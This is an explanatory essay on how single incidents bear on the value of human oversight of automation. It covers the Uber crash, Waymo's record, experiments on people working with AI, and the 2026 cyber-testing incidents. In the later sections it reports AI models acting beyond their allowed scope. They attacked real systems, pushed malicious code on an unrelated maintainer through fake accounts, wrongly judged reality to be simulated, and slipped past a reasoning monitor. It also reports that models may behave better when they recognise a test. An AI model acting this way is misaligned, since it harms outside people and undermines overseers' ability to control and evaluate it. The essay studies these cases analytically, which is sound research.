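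The two failures were connected. Uber held back the automatic braking because a person was there to brake, but that person had stopped watching. The investigators considered such inattention a typical effect of supervising automation. Uber had also removed the second operator from its cars a few months earlier.

Volvo's automatic emergency brake, a simpler system built into the car, might have saved Herzberg, but Uber's system switched it off, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The brake prevented the collision in 17 of them and slowed the impact to below 10 mph in the other three. The crash is therefore better evidence against Uber's combination of software and human supervisor than against automation in general.

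Cameras filmed Uber's operators on every trip, so the company could have estimated how often they stopped watching the road by reviewing a random sample of the recordings. But managers rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones, which is a minimum because they reviewed so few recordings.

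### One death in three million miles

Streetsblog's *Car Companies Failed at Regulating Themselves* (2018) cited the crash as a reason to doubt the industry's safety promises. It reported that Uber's self-driving cars had covered only about 3 million miles before one killed someone, while American drivers averaged one death per 86 million miles.

At the human rate, 3 million miles should produce 3/86 = 0.035 deaths. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.035), or 3.4%. So the crash would have been surprising if Uber's supervised cars were as safe as ordinary drivers.

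The mileage is approximate. Transport Topics' *Uber's Self-Driving Fleet Logs More Than 1 Million Autonomous Miles* reported Uber's count in September 2017, after the first year of its pilot programme. Two days after the crash, Streetsblog (2018) reported that the fleet had driven 2 million miles by that September and was adding another million every 100 days. At that rate, the total would have been nearly 4 million by the time of the crash, which would raise the chance to about 4.5%.

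A single death also leaves the true rate very uncertain. When one death is observed, the exact 95% confidence interval for the expected number of deaths runs from 0.025 to 5.6. Over 3 million miles, that is between 0.84 and 186 deaths per 100 million miles. The human rate, about 1.2, is just inside the interval. Uber's cars could therefore have been as safe as human drivers, but the crash makes a much higher death rate more likely.

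The chance of exactly one death was 25% if Uber's cars were ten times as dangerous as human drivers, and 3.4% if they were equally safe. The likelihood ratio is about 7, so someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should now be 88% sure of the worse one. This death is stronger evidence than most single incidents because deaths are rare and the fleet had not driven far.

The inference is weaker when applied to self-driving cars in general. Several companies were testing at the time, and a critic might have cited whichever company's car killed someone first. If five fleets had each driven 3 million miles at the human death rate, the chance of at least one death would have been 16%. Exactly one death in those 15 million miles would favour the hypothesis that the cars were ten times as dangerous as human drivers over the hypothesis that they were equally safe by only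 about 2 to 1.

| Record with one death | Miles | Deaths expected at the human rate | Chance of at least one death at the human rate | 95% interval for the true rate, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's fleet | 3 million | 0.035 | 3.4% | 0.84 to 186 |
| Five fleets of that size | 15 million | 0.17 | 16% | 0.17 to 37 |
| Tesla's Autopilot | 130 million | 1.5 | 78% | 0.02 to 4.3 |

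The last row shows someone reading too much into one event in automation's favour. FreightWaves' *It's happened*, a report on the Tempe crash, said autonomous vehicles were generally already safer than human drivers. Its evidence was that the first death with Tesla's Autopilot came after 130 million miles. But a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have a 22% chance of getting that far without a death. Autopilot also requires an attentive driver, so its record is not that of a driverless car.

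Critics who blamed Uber in particular could answer the objection about several fleets, because they had reason to single out the company before the crash. Morris (2018), in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*, reported that Uber's cars had failed more often than its competitors' for over a year. BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* found that on one Arizona road in March 2017, people had to take over about every 0.67 miles. Google's rate was about one takeover every 5,000 miles, but Google left routine takeovers out of its count, so the gap looks larger than it was.

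### What a clean record proves

If something has not happened in *n* chances, then by the *rule of three* we can be 95% confident that its rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. This is because an event with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ probability of never happening in *n* independent chances, which falls to 5% when *p* reaches about 3/*n*.

The operator in Tempe had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. If none of those runs ended in a crash, the 95% upper limit on the crash rate was 3/73, or about 4% per run. That record would be compatible with a crash about every 25 runs, even though it would look reassuring to a manager.

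Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A fleet that was 20% safer than human drivers would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it was safer at all, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years.

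*Driving to Safety* concludes that test driving alone cannot establish safety before the cars go on sale. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that models of this kind use an approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters little for the figure of 11 billion miles, since a fleet would have about 100 deaths over that distance, but it matters more for a fleet much safer than people. By an exact calculation, 435 million miles with no more than one death would be enough to show a death rate below the human one, and a fleet 90% safer than people would have a 92% chance of doing so.

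Less serious outcomes need far fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock found that 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to match the rate of reported injuries among human drivers.

### Waymo's record and the human benchmark

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has now driven far enough for such comparisons. By June 2026 it had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. It publishes its crash counts beside an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts include crashes that other people caused.

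| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 |
| Any injury | About 1,024 | About 183 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Injury when one vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but the comparison is still informative because human drivers would have had many more. The 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, or 1% to 15% of the human figure. Waymo gives no separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference.

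*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises earlier, peer-reviewed versions of the comparison. Over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to police. A 2025 paper extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

Most of these researchers work for Waymo, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers. This smaller reduction is consistent with the earlier findings, because the IIHS measure includes many crashes in which nobody was hurt.

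The main dispute is about the human benchmark. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, argues that the question remains open. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) blames inconsistent reporting for the lack of a common yardstick. Several choices affect the result:

- **Unreported crashes.** Drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure to allow for them. Without this correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.
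- **Place.** The human rate of injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo drives and 1.95 in Phoenix. A national average would be a poor comparison for either city.
- **Crashes or vehicles.** A crash between two cars counts once in a list of crashes but twice in a list of crashed vehicles. American drivers had 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing one company's crashed vehicles with everyone's crashes would make the company look worse than it is.
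- **Drivers.** The benchmark includes drunk and distracted people and old cars. A sober, attentive driver is a harder standard, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

None of these choices comes close to reversing the result. Human drivers would be as safe as Waymo's cars only if the benchmark for injury crashes were more than five times too high. Insurance claims provide some evidence on the last point. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

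The limits of the data are more serious. As Quartz (2026) notes, Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped. Waymo's comparison excludes motorways, and its cities get little snow. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, also warns that an average can hide particular dangers, for example if a system reduces the risk to some people by increasing it for others. Waymo's separate figures for pedestrians and cyclists partly address this concern.

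Other companies may be less safe. IIHS points out that they publish little or no mileage, and that no national rule requires them to. Without mileage figures, outsiders can count their crashes but can't calculate a crash rate. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) had mileage for two companies in San Francisco, and found a higher crash rate for Cruise's driverless cars than for Waymo's.

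Waymo's record is strong evidence that its system is safer than ordinary human driving in these cities, but it doesn't show whether a human veto would make the system even safer. People can already respond remotely when a Waymo car signals for guidance, but nobody sits ready to brake. To measure what a supervisor adds, we would need to compare the same software with and without one.

### The rescues that nobody reports

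Waymo made a rough comparison of this kind when most of its cars still had operators. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles of driving with trained operators. It lists 18 collisions and minor contacts that happened, and 29 that Waymo's simulations indicated would have happened if the operator had not taken over.

If the simulations were right, operators prevented 62% of the contacts, about one every 210,000 miles. Most would have been minor, and the figure depends on the company's own model of what would have happened. But it is based on a count of successes and failures over a known distance, and famous rescues lack such a count.

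Claims about human error usually leave out the accidents that people prevent. The NTSB told the US Senate that the large majority of the 36,560 road deaths in 2018 could be "directly linked to human error". This may be true, but people did nearly all the driving that year, so their mistakes would dominate the statistics even if they drove very well. Kalra and Paddock's figures imply one reported injury for every 1.3 million miles driven. Accident reports don't count the times a driver braked for a child or avoided another driver who had drifted out of their lane.

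Aviation has better evidence about ordinary success, because trained observers sometimes sit in the cockpit on routine flights and record what happens. In 2013 a working group of American regulators, airlines and manufacturers used such observations in a report on flight-deck automation. The report found that pilots regularly deal with equipment problems and other risks before they become serious, but that they sometimes rely too much on automation and hesitate to intervene.

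Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA later used the working group's estimate that pilots manage an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights. Airlines made about 244 million jet flights worldwide from 2007 to 2016, which implies nearly 49 million flights with a malfunction. There were 388 accidents in the same period. If human error contributed to 80% of them, a commonly quoted share, it played a part in about 310. Pilots therefore managed a malfunction successfully about 157,000 times for each accident involving human error.

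Most malfunctions are minor, so the ratio doesn't mean that pilots prevented 157,000 accidents for each one they helped cause. It is more useful as a break-even point. If more than one malfunction in 157,000 would have led to an accident without the pilots, they prevented more accidents than their errors contributed to. If the rate was one in 10,000, they prevented about 4,900 accidents. If it was one in a million, they prevented only about 49.

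Nobody has measured that share, and it depends on what would replace the pilots. An aircraft built to fly without them would handle many malfunctions automatically, and might have fewer malfunctions or different ones. The NASA figures are still a good reason to reject the inference that removing people would remove 80% of accidents, because it would also remove everything they do on the flights that end safely.

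### Experiments on people and AI deciding together

Observing normal work shows how often people succeed, but not whether another arrangement would do better. Researchers can test that by giving the same decisions to people, to an AI system, and to both together.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis that pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

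Within that average, the combination tended to beat both people and the AI when people were better at the task, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

A person who catches many of an AI's errors can still make the results worse. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 decisions right. An overseer corrects six of its ten errors but also overrules eight of its 90 correct decisions, so the number of correct decisions falls from 90 to 88. Anyone who heard about only one of the six corrections would think the overseer was making the system better.

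Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis gave people advice from an AI and did not test a formal veto. Most also treated all errors as equally bad. A veto that slightly lowers average accuracy can still be worthwhile if it prevents the few errors that would do the most damage.

More recent experiments have tested professionals. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, along with recommendations from a chatbot. All the doctors had been trained to use AI and were free to ignore the chatbot. For half of them, chosen at random, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those whose recommendations had no errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 21.

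A much larger trial in Sweden had a better outcome. Researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their breast scans read either by two radiologists, the usual practice, or with help from AI. The AI scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores. In 2025 the researchers reported that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support, compared with 5.0 without it. False alarms were about equally common in both groups, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

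In 2026 the researchers reported that 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI support were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 without it. Such a diagnosis can mean that the radiologists missed something. The difference could easily be chance, but the result showed that screening with AI support was not appreciably worse. The trial supports adding AI to radiologists' work, but it can't show whether radiologists using AI do better than AI alone, because it had no group in which only AI read the scans.

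The AI-supported group had about 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women. No single patient's story could have shown this, because nobody can tell which of those women would have gone undiagnosed under the old method. Comparing the two groups shows the difference because the researchers assigned women to them at random and counted false alarms as well as successes.

Gaube and colleagues cite the 2024 meta-analysis among their evidence that oversight can fail easily. But experiments, too, have a weakness as evidence about rare emergencies. The chatbot was wrong in half the cases that the Pakistani doctors in the error group saw, whereas an officer at a missile-warning centre might see one serious false alarm in a career. Since people supervise worst when a machine rarely fails, an experiment with frequent errors may make overseers look more alert than they would be after months without a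 failure.

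## Does an incident tell us about today's AI?

People who cite the warning computer of 1983 or the Uber car of 2018 in a debate about today's AI are arguing by analogy. They reason that because the old system and the new one are alike in some ways, the new one will probably fail, or need a human to intervene, in the same way. The argument is good only if the two systems share the features that produced the old result.

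The philosopher Nancy Cartwright and her co-author Jeremy Hardie explain in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012) why such arguments often go wrong. A cause usually has its effect only when other conditions, which they call *support factors*, are also in place. In one of their examples, malnutrition fell after a programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu taught mothers about nutrition and gave young children extra food. A similar programme in Bangladesh had little effect, and one explanation is that many mothers there did not control what their children ate, because men did the shopping and mothers-in-law shared out the food.

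Governments have made the same mistake with wars and epidemics. Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) examines how American leaders reasoned before sending large forces to Vietnam in 1965. Many compared Vietnam with Korea, where American troops had helped to repel an invasion. George Ball, a senior diplomat, objected that South Korea's government had been stable and that its enemy had openly crossed a border, but his colleagues kept the analogy. Khong found that leaders tend to pick analogies based on surface similarities and keep them when the facts don't fit.

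In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May recommend writing down the similarities and differences between a past event and the present one before drawing any lesson. In 1976, after a new swine flu killed an American soldier, officials thought of the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the expected epidemic did not occur.

### A satellite alarm and a language model

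The table applies this advice to the 1983 alarm by comparing the warning computer with a current language model that assesses threats or acts on them.

| Feature of the 1983 case | Its effect | Is it present with a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| The computer reported only five missiles | The alarm looked odd to anyone who knew what an attack should involve | Not reliably, since a model's errors can look quite ordinary |
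| The crew could look at the satellite image | They had evidence that did not come from the algorithm | Only if the designers keep the original data in view |
| Petrov had worked on the software | He knew it had flaws | Partly, since developers find some flaws only after release |
| The computer could only report | Other people had to act before anything happened | Yes for a model that advises, no for one that acts by itself |
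| Soviet leaders planned to wait for explosions | A false alarm alone was unlikely to cause a launch | It depends on the procedure, whatever the machine |

Procedural safeguards carry over best to today's AI. A government can still require a second kind of evidence, or a delay, before anyone acts on a warning. Petrov's own contribution carries over less well, because he doubted an odd output from a machine that gave no reasons for it. A language model can give reasons, and these can mislead whoever is checking.

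In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. It tested whether automated monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. They would have missed the worst one, because the monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that the whole environment was simulated. A human reader might have been more sceptical, but Petrov's case is not evidence of that, because in 1983 he faced no attempt to argue him out of his doubts.

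The Tempe crash is also only partly relevant to today's AI. Machines have changed a great deal since 2018, so Uber's software from that year is a poor guide to anyone else's now. The operator's inattention is a better guide, because people are no more able to watch a reliable machine for hours than they were then.

Doubt about an analogy should reduce how much a case changes our confidence, just as doubt about Arkhipov's story did. Suppose an incident would raise someone's confidence in a human veto from 50% to 83% if the system involved were like today's AI in the ways that matter, and would not change it otherwise. If there is a 30% chance that the two are alike, their confidence should rise to 60%.

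### Errors that copies share

One person's error is mainly evidence about that person. If half of all officers are careful and wrongly confirm 5% of false alarms, and the other half are careless and wrongly confirm 50%, the average error rate is 27.5%. An officer who wrongly confirms one alarm is probably careless, so his expected error rate rises to 46%, while the expected rate for the officer on the next shift is still 27.5%.

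Every copy of an AI model has the same internal settings. Suppose we think a model is equally likely to be careful or careless. If one copy wrongly confirms an alarm, the expected rate of wrong confirmations rises to 46% for every copy. If it correctly rejects the alarm, the expected rate falls to 21%, again for every copy. Both outcomes are more informative than they would be for a person.

Copies of a model also tend to make the same errors. If 1,000 officers each faced a false alarm, about 275 would wrongly confirm it. With 1,000 copies of the model, the number would be about 50 or about 500, depending on which kind of model it was. A second copy is therefore a weak check on the first, as the Soviet command centres would have been for one another if the same fear had misled them all.

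In one incident in Anthropic's assessment, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company. The company had the same name as the exercise's fictional target, so the model took it to be a permitted target. We can't tell from this how many other runs avoided the mistake, but if copies of a model share a weakness, we would expect several of them to choose the same wrong target, as these four did.

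AI models don't last long. Claude Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, and by late October researchers had published results for several newer Claude models. An officer's habits may last for decades, but a company can retrain or withdraw a model within months.

An incident should count heavily while the same model is in use under similar conditions and nobody has removed the cause. It should count for much less once engineers have identified the fault, corrected it and tested the new version in the situation that exposed it. The faulty chip behind the American alarms of June 1980 was such a fault, although replacing it did not change the checklists that had bomber crews starting their engines. Faults in language models can seldom be fixed by replacing one part. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning in its worst incident, though it found that more training on good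 conduct reduced such reasoning. If the cause lies in a training method that newer models share, the incident is still evidence about them.

### The test of July 2026

If a developer has kept the model and the record of a run, researchers can restart the model from any point in the record. They couldn't do this with Petrov, who would remember the night. They can restart the model many times to see how its output varies by chance, and change one detail to see whether its behavior changes. Anthropic calls this *resampling*.

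In one of Anthropic's incidents, an unreleased research model concluded that the systems it was attacking were real, and stopped. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the record, it continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its stopping the first time may have been luck rather than restraint like Petrov's.

The most thorough replay so far concerns a different event. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well models can attack computer networks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it ran these tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Models had been acting against real people and organisations.

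According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), seven models made 122 runs, and 10 of these contained actions outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 made 43 of the runs and accounted for nine of the 10, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. Its copies shared a tendency to take such actions, but it stayed within the permitted scope in its other 34 runs.

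In the most serious run, Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and failed by the permitted methods. It then submitted malicious code to an open-source project whose maintainer had no connection with the test, and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. An outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious, and nobody approved it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

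Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes the institute's first conclusion, that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new". One run was enough to establish this. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute could not yet determine, among other things, when the agent "understood it was taking real world action".

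The model had internet access, no filters and an instruction to break into something, all of which were support factors for its conduct in Cartwright's sense. XenoSpectrum adds that faulty instructions in some runs prohibited the only intended route, and that Mythos 5 tried that route anyway in seven of 10 such runs. Most of these conditions are absent when someone asks a chatbot for help with a letter. The institute has since stopped giving models internet access in these tests, which removes the opportunity for such conduct but doesn't change the model.

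### Replaying the attack

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the most serious run for the institute. A model can take in only so much text at once, so during a long task it periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and corrected wording that described real people as "personas". They then added as many as 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, or that the attack would affect real people. An AI simulator with no internet connection produced realistic replies to the model's commands.

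The researchers ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification for each of ten models, or 225 per model. The models continued the attack, or prepared to, in 42% of runs. Mythos 5 did so in all 25 of its runs with the full 16 clarifications, so we can be 95% confident that its rate in that situation was at least 89%. Evidence of harm had almost no effect, but adding a section to the summary that told the model not to attack reduced the number to three out of 25.

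The researchers also asked Mythos 5 about the attack directly. When the summary contained about four clarifications, the model usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked when it resumed the task from the same summary. Five other models frequently did the same, though for some of them the gap between answers and actions nearly disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. This is a reason for caution about studies that use a model's answer about what should happen in a crisis to predict what it would do.

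Replays also gave the researchers many statements of the model's reasons, whereas for Petrov we have mainly his memories. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often said the person was simulated, but the evidence it gave was about equally likely whether the person was real or simulated. Its most common argument was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such files. It sometimes pointed out that the project matched the theme of the exercise, but it had found the project by searching for that theme, so the match was a selection effect.

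As the attack went on, Mythos 5 became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated. In 18 of 25 runs, an AI reviewer judged that what the model had seen since the restart suggested the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. They say their evidence for this cause is indirect, because they had little information about the training.

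These results led Anthropic to withdraw an earlier, more forgiving explanation of its own incidents. In July, it had said they were closer to operational failures, because the models regularly described the internet as a simulation. After replaying the incidents, it acknowledged that it had relied too much on what the model said it believed.

### One scenario or a hundred

Replaying one incident 225 times still tests only one scenario. Giving an officer the same alarm 25 times would show only how he responds to that alarm. The replayed scenario was also extreme, since the researchers chose it because it was the worst.

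Replaying a run removes part of the selection, because each ending is sampled anew, but the researchers still selected the situation it starts from. Suppose a model prepares such an attack in one run out of 50, and always goes through with it from there. Replays from that point would give an attack rate of 100%, while replays from the beginning would give 2%. Both rates would be correct, but a manager would need the second to know how often to expect an attack.

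Järviniemi and colleagues therefore built a second test with 100 different simulated cybersecurity challenges, each starting after several failed attempts. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
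| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Six of the eight models, from two companies, made the attempt at least once, so the July incident was not a fluke, and it is some evidence about models that weren't involved. But the rates differ so widely that nobody could have predicted another model's rate from Mythos 5's.

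The zeros in this table can have different causes. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery here, but it frequently continued the attack in the replays, which began after the model had already overcome the early obstacles. Its zero may therefore reflect difficulty more than restraint. The zeros are also less certain than the number of runs suggests. By the rule of three, 300 clean runs give an upper limit of about 1% on the rate. But those runs covered only 100 scenarios, so the limit on the share of new scenarios that might provoke an attack is nearer 3%, and it applies only to scenarios of the same kind.

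Opus 5.5 did well in both tests, but this is weaker evidence that a newer model has lost the fault than it seems, because a model may recognise a test. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may attack more freely than it would in reality, so a test would overstate the danger. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret. But a model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual. Mythos 5 raised this suspicion in only 2% of its runs, and the newer Claude models raised it much more often.

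XenoSpectrum describes a disagreement about the cause of the improvement. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while the institute cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test. If Mythos 5.1 would attack as often as Mythos 5, in 60% of runs, except that it never attacks when it recognises a test, then recognising nine tests in ten would still leave a rate of 6%. To get down to 0.3%, it would have to recognise 99.5% of them. Recognition would therefore have to be nearly perfect to explain the improvement alone, which is possible because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

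The newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did worse in Anthropic's simulation of its own worst incident than in the institute's hundred scenarios. They took severely harmful action about 30% of the time in the simulation, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5, but had rates of 1% or less in the institute's scenarios. The newer models improved on Mythos 5 in both tests, but the size of the improvement depends so heavily on the scenario that neither figure shows how the models behave in general.

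In Anthropic's replication, the newer models took harmful action only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against disregarding those runs, because the models in the real incidents made the same statement when it was false. They also cite OpenAI's finding that 0.76% of its internal traffic with a model included such statements, although the work was real.

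Replays can't show how often people catch such attacks. Researchers now have thousands of runs from which to estimate how often models attempt them, but only one case of an outside developer who read the code and raised the alarm. To estimate how often people catch them, researchers would have to send a mix of sound and harmful changes to many consenting maintainers.

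## How vivid cases move people, and when weak evidence still justifies a safeguard

Even if researchers measured how often people catch a machine's errors, readers might soon forget the figure and remember Petrov. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2022) studied this kind of forgetting. The researchers told participants about invented products and asked how likely a randomly chosen review of each was to be positive. Without further information, the right answer was 50%. Each participant then received a statistic about one product, a story about another and nothing about a third. One statistic was that four of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. One story described a negative review by Justin, whose sushi fell apart and whose waiter was rude.

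The 984 participants in the main experiment gave their estimates immediately and again a day later. Graeber and colleagues found that statistics initially moved the estimates by about 20 percentage points and stories by about 18. After a day, the effect had fallen to about 5 points for statistics and 12 for stories. The published version, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), reports declines of 73% for statistics and 32% for stories.

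Suppose someone hears a story that favours human oversight and a statistic against it, and the two effects add together. On the first day, this person moves 2 points against oversight. By the next day, they have moved 7 points in favour of it without learning anything new.

The statistic is also the better evidence. If we ignore the details of Justin's meal, a person with a uniform prior should estimate the chance of a positive review at about 33% after either one negative review or four positive reviews out of 13. But one more positive review should raise the first estimate to 50% and the second only to 38%. People who remember only the story therefore keep the less reliable estimate.

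Stories lost their advantage when participants read many similar ones. Petrov may be easy to remember partly because few people have read about other duty officers.

*When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 61 papers. It found that anecdotes influenced people more than statistics did when people were emotionally engaged, for example because the issue involved a severe threat or their own health. Statistics had more influence when engagement was low. This suggests that we should expect anecdotes to be especially powerful in debates about nuclear war.

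Correcting a story may not remove its effect. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) showed 1,500 people an analyst's verdict on each of four invented companies, two of them with a short story added. They then revealed that some verdicts were about a different company, so participants should have ignored them. These verdicts still moved beliefs by about 1 percentage point without a story and 4.2 points with one. Roughly a third of the extra effect appeared among people who said the story had not influenced them.

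The effect is small, but it could matter for a story people often get wrong. Someone who first heard that Petrov kept the alarm from his superiors may still have some of the confidence this gave them in human judgment, even after learning that headquarters already had the alarm.

### Judging decisions by their results

People also judge decisions by how they turned out, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition. A bypass operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician went ahead. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated this decision 0.85 on average if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died.

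The physician took the same gamble in both versions. If the man had ten years left without the operation and survivors of it had 15 years, operating gave him an average of 13.8 years (0.92 × 15). The decision was therefore reasonable whether or not he survived.

The students rated both versions, and many said they had repeated their earlier answers, which probably reduced the difference between their ratings. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The difference was larger, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. Even among participants who said outcomes should not count, it was 0.64.

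Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is legitimate evidence when we don't know what the decision-maker knew. If all we know about an operation is that it went wrong, we can reasonably suspect a bad decision. In Petrov's case the outcome adds little evidence of good judgment, since an officer who habitually disbelieved alarms would have reached the same outcome.

Near misses can mislead managers in a similar way. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that organisations count near misses as successes and feel safer afterwards. In one experiment, people controlling a simulated Mars rover decided whether to keep driving in dangerous weather. Everyone saw the same failure data, but only one group read an extra paragraph about earlier near misses, and that group was more willing to take the risk.

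Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people take more risks after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions if they see it as one that almost did.

Experts have their own biases about near misses. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow asked specialists how easily events such as the Cuban missile crisis could have ended differently. Those who trusted a general theory, such as the theory that nuclear deterrence reliably prevents war, tended to reject claims that "it nearly happened" when these conflicted with the theory, but accepted them more readily when they supported it.

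More open-minded specialists were prone to the opposite error. When they imagined many specific ways the crisis could have led to war, they judged these so likely that their probabilities for all outcomes added up to more than 100%. For example, someone might give peace a 90% chance and each of five separate paths to war a 4% chance, for a total of 110%. A detailed account of how the 1983 alarm might have led to war could inflate people's estimates in the same way.

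### Reactions to a machine's mistakes

People generalise more from a machine's failure than from a person's. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested this in 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In one, 205 people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly home care was cut from 56 hours to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. Each group then rated how likely a different algorithm or person, respectively, was to make such errors in Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

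This seems to be because people think algorithms are all alike. In another study, Longoni and colleagues told some participants that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms, so the algorithms had little in common. These participants rated the new algorithm at 4.64 and the new person at 4.45, a difference that could easily be chance. Generalising from one algorithm to another is sensible if both are copies of the same model, but another state may use an entirely different program.

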